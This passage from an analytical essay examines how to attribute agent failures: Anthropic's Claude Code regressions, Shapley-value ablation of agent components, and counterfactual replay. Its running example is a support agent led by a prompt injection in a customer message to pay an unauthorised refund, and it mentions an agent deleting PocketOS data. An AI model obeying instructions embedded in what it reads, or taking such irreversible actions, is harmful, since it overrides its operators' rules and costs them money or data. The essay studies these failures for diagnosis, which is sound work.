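The PocketOS deletion was a single event that took nine seconds, but in March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained of a decline over several weeks. The agent seemed to become less intelligent, more forgetful and more repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model and finds no fault in the model itself. Finding these changes required comparing versions of the agent over many runs. Shapley values suit this kind of comparison. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, they also divide a total into shares.

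### Three changes that looked like one decline

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less intelligent and the waits much shorter. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off.

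The 26 March change affected memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The bug also made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have cached, and Anthropic believes this explains a separate complaint that usage limits were running out too fast.

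On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. The same day, it added a limit on length to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every session. The limit was 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final replies, unless the task needed more.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | those who kept the default |
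| Earlier reasoning cleared every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | those who resumed a session after an hour or more |
| Brevity instruction | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | users of these models generally |

A user of Opus 4.6 who kept the default settings and often left sessions idle would have encountered two of the three faults on 2 April, only the bug on 8 April, none on 12 April and the brevity instruction on 17 April. A user who always chose high effort and never took a long break would have noticed nothing until 16 April. When Anthropic pooled the complaints, they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling them from normal variation in feedback.

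Anthropic's staff also had trouble reproducing the problem. Many of them used a different build from the public one, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had already passed code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find its cause.

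Anthropic's API, through which other software reaches the same models, showed no decline, which is the evidence that the model was not at fault. The software developer Willison (2026) also took Anthropic's account to mean that the harness was at fault, not the models. But Anthropic's post gives no measurements for this point, and the symptoms alone would not have identified the cause. Claude's answers had also worsened in August and September 2025, that time because of three infrastructure bugs (Willison, 2025).

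InfoQ describes a user's audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. This fits the three changes, but a record of the agent's behaviour does not separate the effect of lower effort from the effect of lost reasoning. Users also suspected a setting that hid the model's thinking from the screen. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that it changed only the display. InfoQ also mentions a user whose script countered five bad habits at once and improved the output, and treats this as validating Anthropic's diagnosis of the brevity instruction. That seems too generous, because the result doesn't show which of the five corrections improved the output.

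### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic had tested the brevity instruction for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. During the investigation, its engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

This procedure, called ablation, removes one component, leaves everything else unchanged and reruns the evaluation. It applies the but-for test to an average score. The 3% drop is the only figure Anthropic published for the harm done by any of the three changes. It comes from one of an unstated number of evaluations, so chance may have contributed, although the drop appeared with both models.

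The figure also applies only to that line in that prompt. Anthropic writes that the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and Jarmak writes that an ablation result depends on the configuration from which the component was removed. Like the but-for test, ablation also handles redundant causes poorly. If a prompt contains two reminders to run the tests and either is enough, ablation gives both a value of zero. If two components help only in combination, removing either loses the whole benefit, so ablation counts that benefit twice.

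Experiments on agents run into these difficulties. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) measures four parts of an agent's prompt by adding each part alone and by removing each from the full set. The gain from all four together was far below the sum of their separate gains. *YouRA* (2026) reports that removing any one of four components from a research agent lowered its score across 30 pairings of a model with a task, but the drops were too similar to rank the components.

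The alternative is to test components in combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four components that covers eight of the sixteen possible combinations, chosen so that the effect of a single component can't be confused with the effect of a pair. A Shapley calculation normally needs all sixteen.

### Shares that add up

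Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members, called players. A coalition S is any subset of the players, and its value v(S) measures what they achieve without the others. For an agent, the players can be its components, and v(S) can be the agent's score when only the components in S are present.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the value by imagining that the players join in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's Shapley value is the average change in v at the moment that player joins. For player i among a set N of n players, this gives

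φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the player's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, provides numbers to try this on. An agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles. The score, F₁, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap with the correct answer. The bare agent scored 0.047. It scored 0.284 with tools, 0.075 with memory and 0.180 with both. With two players there are two orders, so:

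- φ(tools) = ½ [(0.284 − 0.047) + (0.180 − 0.075)] = 0.171
- φ(memory) = ½ [(0.075 − 0.047) + (0.180 − 0.284)] = −0.038

The two values add up to 0.133, which is exactly the gain from the bare agent to the agent with both components. This property is one of four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the full group's score and the empty group's.
- Symmetry: players who make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
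- Null player: a player who never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's values in them are added too.

No other formula satisfies all four axioms. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original three axioms, the first of which covers both efficiency and null players. Efficiency and symmetry imply that the two redundant reminders would share equally in the benefit that ablation misses.

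### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu's full experiment has five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each is a block of text in the system prompt. "Memory" here is a 302-character instruction to keep track of what the agent has learned, so strictly it belongs to the scaffold. Liu ran all 2⁵ = 32 combinations on 100 HotpotQA questions and on 100 maths problems from another benchmark, GSM8K, and calculated these Shapley values:

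| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning's value on HotpotQA is probably negative, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003. Memory's value is not significantly different from zero. Tool use has a value larger than the full agent's gain of 0.163 over the bare agent, because two other components have negative values. Part of tool use's lead is an artefact, because the text block for tools also contains the command for submitting an answer, so agents without that block had no proper way to submit one.

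Memory's value depends on what else is present, and on GSM8K its contribution even changes sign:

| Memory added to | Accuracy without memory (95% interval) | Accuracy with memory (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and reflection | 0.330 (0.24 to 0.42) | 0.380 (0.29 to 0.47) | +0.050 |
| Tools, reflection and reasoning | 0.430 (0.33 to 0.53) | 0.420 (0.32 to 0.52) | −0.010 |

With 100 problems, one change amounts to five more correct answers and the other to one fewer. The intervals overlap widely and Liu ran each GSM8K combination only once, so the change of sign may be due to chance.

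The HotpotQA data give a better idea of how much chance matters. Liu published all 32 scores, and memory's value is an average over the 16 combinations that lack it. In the original run, adding memory raised the score in three of the 16 cases and lowered it in 13. Liu also repeated some combinations with ten random seeds, which covers four of the 16 cases:

| Memory added to | Change in the original run | Change, average of ten seeds |
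|---|---|---|
| Tools | −0.104 | −0.006 |
| Tools and reflection | −0.008 | 0.000 |
| Planning, tools and reasoning | +0.063 | 0.000 |
| Planning, tools, reasoning and reflection | −0.044 | +0.007 |

The large effects nearly vanish when averaged over ten seeds. Using those averages for these four cases and leaving the other twelve unchanged moves memory's Shapley value from −0.016 to about −0.004. Liu's values are exact in that they cover every coalition, but they are only as reliable as the 32 scores. It is a more robust finding that tools alone beat the full set of components, scoring 0.233 against 0.177 on average over the ten seeds.

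Liu gives two answers on whether context matters. One is that developers can assess components independently, because a simple model in which each component adds a fixed amount explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. But the presence or absence of tools alone explains about 86%, which leaves little variation from which to judge the other four components.

The Shapley values also apply only to the model they were measured on. Adding reflection to tools lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter version. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the combinations that Liu tried all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the components beyond tool use added almost nothing. Current models are stronger still, and these results provide little evidence about which components they need.

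### Changing the baseline or the score

Most agents can't run without some of their parts, so a part can't always be removed. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces modules instead. Its benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and Llama3-8B runs all four by default. The benchmark tests all 16 ways of assigning the modules to Llama3-8B or a second model, and v(S) is the success rate when the second model runs the modules in S.

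On operating-system tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate from 1% to 61%. Reasoning accounted for 0.458 of the gain, planning for 0.078 and action for 0.071, while reflection scored −0.008. Each figure compares two models in the same role. When the larger Llama3-70B was used on ticket-ordering tasks, its action module scored −0.275. This means the larger model did worse in that role than the smaller one, not that the agent could order tickets without an action module.

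A different default model therefore gives different values. Yang and colleagues repeated the robot-cooperation tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default and checked how often pairs of test models kept their order. The order held for 92% of pairs in reasoning, 86% in action, 72% in planning and 58% in reflection. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so the reflection ranking depended heavily on the default model.

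*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) still removes components but changes what v measures. The players are tools, such as a calculator or a stock-price lookup. The coalition value v is the similarity in meaning between the agent's response with some of the tools and its response with all of them. Eight tools have 256 subsets, so Horovicz samples about 130. In one test with seven prompts, the tool the prompt called for averaged 0.53 and four irrelevant tools averaged 0.07.

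This score does not measure correctness. If the shop's agent quotes a $500 refund limit from an outdated page, the lookup tool scores as highly as it would for a correct quote, because the agent would have answered differently without the tool. Horovicz reports that removing the highest-scoring tool reduced response quality by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring one. But Horovicz again measures quality by similarity to the original response, so the test partly repeats the calculation it is meant to check.

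| Study | Players | In place of a missing player | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | five blocks of prompt text | nothing | the block raised the score on average |
| Yang and colleagues | four modules | the same module run by the default model | the test model did better in that role |
| Horovicz | tools | nothing | the tool moved the response towards the full agent's |

For Claude Code, the natural players are the three changes, and the baseline is the previous version. The changes can be combined in eight ways, but a user who kept the default settings and updated promptly saw at most five, because Anthropic added the brevity instruction after undoing the other two changes. An auditor would have to build and test the rest.

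### From an average to one failure

Suppose a user's agent lost track of its plan on 8 April. Anthropic had restored the higher default effort the day before and had not yet added the brevity instruction. Shares calculated over all three changes would still assign some of the blame to the lower effort setting and the brevity instruction.

Liu's error analysis has real examples of this gap. On 19 HotpotQA questions, the agent with only tools succeeded and the full agent failed. Planning disrupted 16 of the 19, memory and reflection 13 each, and reasoning 11. On 13 questions, at least one component could be added without disrupting the agent, but another could not. Planning has the worst average, but blaming it every time would have been wrong for three of these failures.

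Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the averaging over tasks comes from the choice of v, not from the formula. By additivity, a component's value over 100 questions is the mean of its values on the individual questions. An investigator can also define v for a single incident, or treat the steps of one run as the players. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to individual harms with more than one sufficient cause. For an agent, though, v would usually be a probability of failure, and estimating it means running every coalition many times.

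Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object to those reruns in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, both because of their cost and because removing one agent from a group changes what all the later agents read, so the new run may have little to do with the original. Their method uses a single recorded run. A language model traces each scored part of the output back to the pieces of text that support it and notes which agent wrote them. If agent B found the evidence and agent E turned it into the answer, each gets half the credit. An agent that rephrased the evidence gets no credit if E didn't need the new version.

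In a medical question-answering test, this method needed 86% fewer model calls than a full Shapley calculation and ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But it relies on a language model's judgement of what supported what. Jiang and colleagues checked some of those judgements with interventions, and they do not claim that only one support graph is correct. They also found a serious limitation for investigating failures: an agent that contributed little to the output could sometimes still do a lot of damage by failing.

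### Who counts as a player

Five conditions had to hold together for PocketOS to lose its data. If each condition is a player, and v is 1 when all five are present and 0 otherwise, a condition changes v only when it joins last, so each gets 1/5. Railway supplied two of them, the immediate deletion and the backups that disappeared with the volume, so its share is 2/5. If we count Railway's two conditions as one, there are four players and its share falls to 1/4. If we count the missing confirmation and the missing undo period separately, Railway has three of six conditions and its share rises to 1/2.

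*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies the same effect in markets for training data. When n players are all necessary and one splits into k, its total share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every listed player its exact Shapley value and also remove the incentive to split. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows that, in voting games, splitting in two multiplies a player's share by at most 2n/(n + 1). Railway's rise from 1/4 to 2/5 reaches that limit. Splitting can also reduce a player's share.

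Redundant causes create a similar problem. If an outdated page and an outdated note would each have produced the wrong refund quote, each gets 1/2. If the lookup tool also held a second copy of the page, each of the three sources would get 1/3, and the tool's supplier would get 2/3 for the two copies. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that duplication never lowers a player's total in games where each new player adds less than it would have added to a smaller group.

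Sellers in a data market want to split into several contributors because each Shapley share is a payment. After a failure the shares assign blame, so the incentive reverses. Railway would prefer to describe its service as one component, while its customers would prefer to list its many parts separately.

Shapley anticipated part of the issue in his 1967 model of small landowners who farm together, where dividing already small players into smaller ones hardly changes the values. That doesn't help when every condition is necessary, because the limit, 2n/(n + 1), approaches 2 as the number of players grows.

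Burnat and Davidson propose grouping identities that evidence shows belong together and calculating values for the groups. In data markets, a seller who divides a dataset cleanly between two accounts leaves no trace in the data, so the market needs other evidence of ownership. Ownership should be easier to establish in agent incidents, since contracts usually show who supplies which service.

A related rule, the Owen value, also gives each individual player a share. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains it as a two-step calculation in which groups divide the total and members then divide their group's share. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the corresponding order of joining, in which other groups join all at once and members of the player's own group join one at a time. If Railway's two conditions form a group and the other three stand alone, Railway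 gets 1/4, or 1/8 for each condition. Railway's total stays at 1/4 however many conditions an auditor lists for it.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) object in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that grouping allows another manipulation, in which a company splits into subsidiaries whose values, under fairly common conditions, add up to more than the company's did. They propose adding up the Shapley values of a group's individual members, and prove that only this rule satisfies their axioms, one of which requires that a group's value not depend on how others are grouped. For PocketOS, this rule brings Railway back to 2/5. The proposal works for training data because a dataset contains a fixed number of examples, but the conditions behind an incident have no fixed number.

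The choice between 1/4 and 2/5 therefore depends on whether the parties can more easily agree on who owns what or on a list of conditions. They could also agree to unequal weights. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue that a weighted Shapley value matches the two steps in an American restatement of tort law, which apportions harm first by causation and then by responsibility. Someone still has to decide how responsible each party was to set the weights.

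## The refund agent and counterfactual replay

Dividing responsibility among components means comparing whole versions of an agent. A developer with a full recording of one failed run can take a more direct approach by going back to a point in the run, changing one thing and letting the agent continue. Shah built an open-source tool for this, Causal Agent Replay, and explains it with the example of a support agent that pays a refund it should have refused.

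The customer's message contains a prompt injection, an embedded instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Shah considers it a category error to blame the refund call, the most obvious candidate, because it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier. That is a little strong, since an approval gate at the refund call would also have stopped the payment. But to find out why the agent obeyed the instruction, an engineer has to look at the decision.

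### Going back one step

To test a step, the investigator restores the state from which the agent acted, keeps every earlier action unchanged, and makes one change. The agent then chooses all its later actions anew. Because the model samples its actions at random, one rerun proves little, so the investigator runs the agent forward many times and compares failure rates, with an uncertainty interval around each. This method assumes that the restored state matches the original.

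Shah defines five operations, which test different parts of the agent:

| Operation | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | nothing, except that the same model draws its action again | how much the outcome depended on that draw |
| Action | the agent's action, set to a chosen one | the decision, or a scaffold rule that would have blocked it |
| Observation | the result that the tool returned | the tool |
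| Context | the history that the model reads | the memory, or the prompt |
| Policy | the model, from this step onward | the model |

Replacing an observation is the cleanest test of a component, because the investigator can swap an outdated policy page for the current one and leave the rest alone. Editing the context is more ambiguous. Removing a stored note tests the memory, while rewriting the standing instructions tests the scaffold. In Shah's example, the edit would remove part of the customer's message, which belongs to none of the agent's components. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that an error may already have had effects outside the conversation. If the investigator edits the error out of the history after the refund has gone out, the agent reads a harmless conversation while the money is missing,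 a combination that no real run would produce.

None of the five operations changes the scaffold's control loop or gives the agent a tool it lacks. Ma and colleagues, whose method DoVer tests diagnoses by editing instructions and plans, ran into this limit. In one run they told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Changing the messages alone would not have revealed the missing tool. After they added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, three runs that had been inconclusive succeeded with edited instructions.

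Swapping the model can turn a failure into a success without locating the fault in the original run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, describe a household task that an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B had failed. When the more capable Qwen3.8-flash took over, it succeeded from every point they tried, with or without a correction. That result would still interest someone choosing a model.

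### Why early steps look guilty

Suppose an investigator resamples each of the refund agent's four steps, with 20 reruns per step. A rerun fails if the agent pays the refund. The counts below are invented. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which are a standard choice for proportions and which Shah also uses.

| Redrawn from | Failed reruns | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 4 of 20 | 20% (8% to 42%) |
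| Deciding to refund | 5 of 20 | 25% (11% to 47%) |
| Calling the refund tool | 20 of 20 | 100% (84% to 100%) |
| Writing the confirmation | 20 of 20 | 100% (84% to 100%) |

Redrawing the order lookup seems to prevent most failures, although nothing was wrong with the lookup, because the agent also redraws every later step, including the decision. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah instead picks the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. Here that is the decision, and redrawing only the steps after it no longer rescues the run. In a synthetic three-step model where Shah had made the middle step decisive, the rule found that step.

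The answer depends on how many reruns the investigator makes. Suppose the agent reverses its decision at the refund call in 5% of reruns, which rescues those runs from failure. If the investigator uses an ordinary percentile bootstrap, which resamples the observed outcomes, the interval excludes zero only when at least four runs are rescued, whether there are 20 reruns or 200. With 20 reruns, the expected number of rescues is one, so the rule will almost always stop at the decision. With 200, the expected number is ten, so the rule will usually select the refund call. More reruns should make the finding more precise without moving it to another step. An investigator can avoid this problem by setting a minimum effect in advance, say a 20-point fall in the failure rate.

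The failure rate also doesn't have to rise steadily as the redraw starts later in a run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent at a simulated online retailer that had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It failed because its email to the customer, at step 43 of 44, was missing something. Three of five reruns succeeded when the agent redrew everything from the email onward, but none did when it started from step 35, presumably because it made other mistakes on the way. Five reruns are very few, but an early redraw gives an agent new chances to fail as well as to recover.

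The effect of intervening on a component should also be measured against reruns without the intervention. Suppose the investigator deletes the embedded instruction before the decision and only 1 of 20 reruns fails, compared with 5 of 20 when the instruction is left in place. The failure rate is 95 percentage points lower than in the recorded run, but rerunning the decision with the instruction still there already lowers it by 75 points. Deleting the instruction accounts for the other 20, and even that is uncertain, because 1 in 20 and 5 in 20 are too close to tell apart statistically. The investigator would need about 50 reruns with the instruction and 50 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

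### Two steps that both had to go wrong

The latest-step rule has more trouble when two mistakes jointly cause a failure. Shah tests this with a second synthetic model, in which a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, as they did in the recorded run. He gives the total effect as 1 − q² = 0.91, so each step goes wrong with probability q = 0.3 when redrawn.

If the agent redraws from the first step, it redraws both, and the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If it redraws only the second, the first mistake stays in place and the rate falls to 0.3. For the Shapley values, the players are the steps. A step that belongs to a coalition keeps its recorded action, and the agent redraws the others. The coalition value v is the failure rate, so it is 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with either one held and 1 with both held. Each step's Shapley value is therefore

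½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

| | First step | Second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate when redrawn from here | 0.09 | 0.30 | |
| Drop from the recorded failure | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Cause under the latest-step rule | no | yes | |
| Shapley value, calculated | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value, Shah's estimate | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.909, with a third, irrelevant step |

Except for Shah's estimates, the values compared in the table are derived from q = 0.3, not measured in an experiment. The single-step effects add up to far more than the total effect, as Shah also found in his simulation. The latest-step rule picks only the second step, although both mistakes were necessary, and it would have picked the other mistake if they had happened in the opposite order. If either mistake had been enough by itself to cause the failure, the rule would have picked the first step,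 because redrawing the second could no longer have rescued the run. An auditor who reports that "the point of commitment was step 2" is saying when the run became hard to save, not that step 1 was harmless.

Shapley values give the better answer here, but they do worse on the refund agent. Holding the recorded refund call fixed guarantees the failure, whatever the agent decided before it. Holding the decision fixed guarantees it too, because the call always follows. When the agent redraws both steps, the failure rate is 0.25, so each step gets ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The refund call, which Shah would not blame, gets as much as the decision. This figure also depends on some strange runs, in which the agent decides to refuse the refund and the investigator makes it pay anyway.

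Testing every coalition is also impractical, because a run of 40 steps has about a trillion of them. Shah instead samples random orders of the steps and estimates the failure rate again whenever a coalition comes up again. Reusing the first estimate would save reruns, but it would hide the variation between reruns and make the intervals too narrow.

### When the agent always makes the same mistake

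Resampling can only detect mistakes that the model sometimes avoids. If the refund agent obeyed the embedded instruction every time, every rerun would fail, the latest-step rule would return no cause, and all the Shapley values would be zero. In the two-step model, each step's share is (1 − q²)/2, which falls from 0.455 to 0.095 as q rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

If one step goes wrong more often than the other, the rarer mistake gets most of the credit. Suppose the first step goes wrong in 90% of redraws and the second in 10%. The first step's share is then 0.055 and the second's is 0.855. This resembles how Halpern and Hitchcock rank causes by normality, and it fits how people talk about accidents. But an auditor could easily misread the shares, since a model that makes a mistake 90% of the time is surely a bigger problem than one that makes it 10% of the time.

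Canale and Soulis collected failures that resampling would miss. They kept only runs where the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They replayed the agent's own action at the first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and required that no more than 20% of the continuations succeed. On average, 3.5% did. Another model then read each failed run and replaced one action. Replacements from the highest-scoring of the 13 models tested raised the success rate by 51 percentage points compared with the agent's original actions at the same steps. So in many of these runs a different action would have prevented the failure, but the agent was very unlikely to take it on its own.

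### Putting in a correction

Most replay methods substitute a better action instead of waiting for the agent to produce one. *CausalFlow* has a language model write three small corrections for each step and marks the step as responsible if at least one succeeds. Across four benchmarks, this repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. *CausalFlow* describes actual re-execution only for MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. For the other three benchmarks, which account for nearly two-thirds of the 555 repairs, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 of these predictions by hand on each of two web-search benchmarks and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could judge.

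On MBPP, the method repaired 41.2% of failures. Self-Refine, a simpler technique in which the model criticises its whole answer and rewrites it, repaired 80.3%. *CausalFlow* defends its method on the grounds that its edits were smaller. This is a fair point about attribution, because a complete rewrite that passes the tests doesn't show which step was wrong, but Self-Refine was clearly better for an engineer who just wants working code. The paper also lists 523 passes and 488 failures on MBPP, a total of 1,011 results for only 947 problems, so both repair rates in *CausalFlow* may be off by a few points.

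The pipeline in *AgenTracer* (2025) takes its corrections from an oracle, a source that already has the correct actions for the agent. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a diagnosis by replay, as Ma and colleagues do, but then uses the result to revise the diagnosis. On four benchmarks, this method located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same auditor.

| Source | What replaces the original step | What counts as a positive result |
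|---|---|---|
| Shah | a new draw from the same model | the failure rate falls detectably |
| *CausalFlow* | three corrections written by a model | any one of them rescues the run |
| *AgenTracer* | a correct action from an oracle | the step proves decisive |
| Ma and colleagues | an instruction or plan that fits a diagnosis | at least two of three reruns succeed |
| Lin and colleagues | a patch that fits a diagnosis | failure turns into success |
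| Canale and Soulis | a single tool call | success rises above the rate with the original action |

### Good corrections and innocent steps

A corrected run can succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. In one run, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they never found the data. When rerun without any correction, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general weather patterns. The run counted as repaired under the benchmark's test, although the agents still couldn't extract the data from the page.

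A rerun can also fail by chance. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed, even with the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, set to zero. Restarting the failed tasks without guidance, up to three times, repaired 6.9% of them. A single intervention repaired 20.2% when made at a step with visible symptoms of failure and 3.7% when made at a random step. The targeted interventions clearly did more than give the agents another try. But they combined a well-chosen step with advice on what to do there, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

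Chance matters most when a test requires only one success. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step with the agent's own action, 27.7% succeeded. At that rate, a step unrelated to the failure would have a 1 − 0.723³, or 62%, chance of passing a test that requires one success in three tries, and a 19% chance of passing the two-of-three test of Ma and colleagues. The background rate may well have been lower on the *CausalFlow* benchmarks, but the paper reports no such control.

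Even a correction that reliably prevents the failure can identify a step that was not a mistake. Suppose an investigator replaces the refund agent's order lookup with a search of the refund policy. The agent reads that large refunds need a manager's approval and does not follow the embedded instruction. The lookup would then count as responsible, even though it was sensible, only because someone thought of a correction that fits at that step.

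The prompts in *CausalFlow* make this more likely because they show the correcting model the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers left the answer out, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions. On MBPP the share rose slightly, probably because the tests already define what a correct program must do. Canale and Soulis reduce the risk by allowing only one tool call and discarding or shortening any free text, so that the corrector can't pass advice to the agent. Their method can still identify two steps for one failure. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed. They accept both corrections, and say that an effective intervention is not the same as a root cause.

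The Halpern-Pearl definition has the same problem because it requires only that some alternative value would have prevented the outcome. An agent's action can be almost any text, and at nearly every step before the refund the agent could have stopped and asked a person. If that alternative is allowed everywhere, nearly every step is a cause. An auditor should decide which alternatives to allow before testing. These could be the actions the model takes at least occasionally when it resamples the step, or the actions the company's procedures required.

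The result of a replay also depends on which model continues the run. Liao and Liang looked for the point in each failed run where a correction helped most. When they split the agent's own reruns into two halves, the halves agreed on that point in 62% of household tasks. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, continued the runs, its results agreed with the original agent's in only 32%. A further-trained version of the original model was an even worse substitute for choosing corrections. This is a problem for auditors, because a supplier may have updated the model between the incident and the investigation.

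### Holding the randomness fixed

In all the reruns so far, the model's outputs were sampled again with new random numbers. But a question about one particular run, such as whether this agent would have paid this refund without the embedded instruction, seems to require changing the instruction and keeping everything else the same, including the random numbers used in sampling.

Gumbel-max sampling makes this possible. The model gives each option i a probability pᵢ. The sampler adds a random number gᵢ from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of that probability, and picks the option with the highest total:

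chosen option = the i with the largest ln pᵢ + gᵢ

This selects each option with exactly its probability pᵢ. The input text affects the probabilities but not the noise, so an investigator can change the text, recompute the probabilities and reuse the same noise.

In a simplified example, the agent either pays or refuses the refund, and its true probability of paying is 25% with the instruction and 5% without it. With the instruction, the agent pays if the net noise towards paying exceeds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Without it, the threshold is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the recorded noise was 1.8, the agent paid because of the instruction and would otherwise have refused. If it was 3.2, the agent would have paid anyway. Rerunning the agent without the instruction and with fresh noise gives a 5% failure rate in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

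The Halpern-Pearl definition identifies causes within a fixed context, which includes the randomness. Resampling changes that context, so it compares the recorded run with other runs the agent might have had. If the randomness stayed fixed and nothing else changed, the agent would repeat the recorded run, so Shah's resampling operation has no direct counterpart in the definition.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model take its most probable option each time, which changes its behaviour rather than holding the noise fixed. Liao and Liang found that agents' success rates on household tasks were 8 to 13 percentage points lower when corrections were chosen with zero-temperature reruns than when they were chosen from the agents' normal random behaviour. One reason was that an agent without randomness tends to repeat its mistakes.

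Holding the noise fixed is difficult in practice. Someone has to record it, or the seed that generated it, and users of a hosted model usually can't. Shah notes that hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, because of rounding and the way servers group requests, while a local model that handles one request at a time repeats exactly with a fixed seed. Tools can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored runs matched the original only after they saved the position of the random-number stream that decided when a simulated tool failed. A deeper problem is that a real model draws one word or word fragment at a time. Once the two versions of a run diverge, the noise for the fiftieth word applies to a different sentence, and it is unclear what holding the noise fixed means.

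An auditor without the recorded noise can still put limits on the probability that the instruction was a but-for cause of this refund. The agent pays in 25 of every 100 draws with the instruction and 5 of every 100 without it. However the two sets of draws are linked, at most 5 of the 25 refunds would also have been paid without the instruction, so the probability is at least 80%. Gumbel-max sampling gives exactly 80%, and other ways of linking the draws can give more. But if removing the instruction had lowered the rate only from 70% to 50%, the probability would lie between 29% and 71%. The auditor could then show that the instruction made such refunds more common, but not whether it had probably caused this one.

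## The lost payment message and the three methods compared

An investigator has to replay a language model many times because its choices are partly random. One replay is enough for an ordinary program that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, used such programs to test several ways of assigning blame for failed payments. The tests used no language model, so they provide little evidence about how often real agents fail, but they make it easy to see where the methods assign blame differently.

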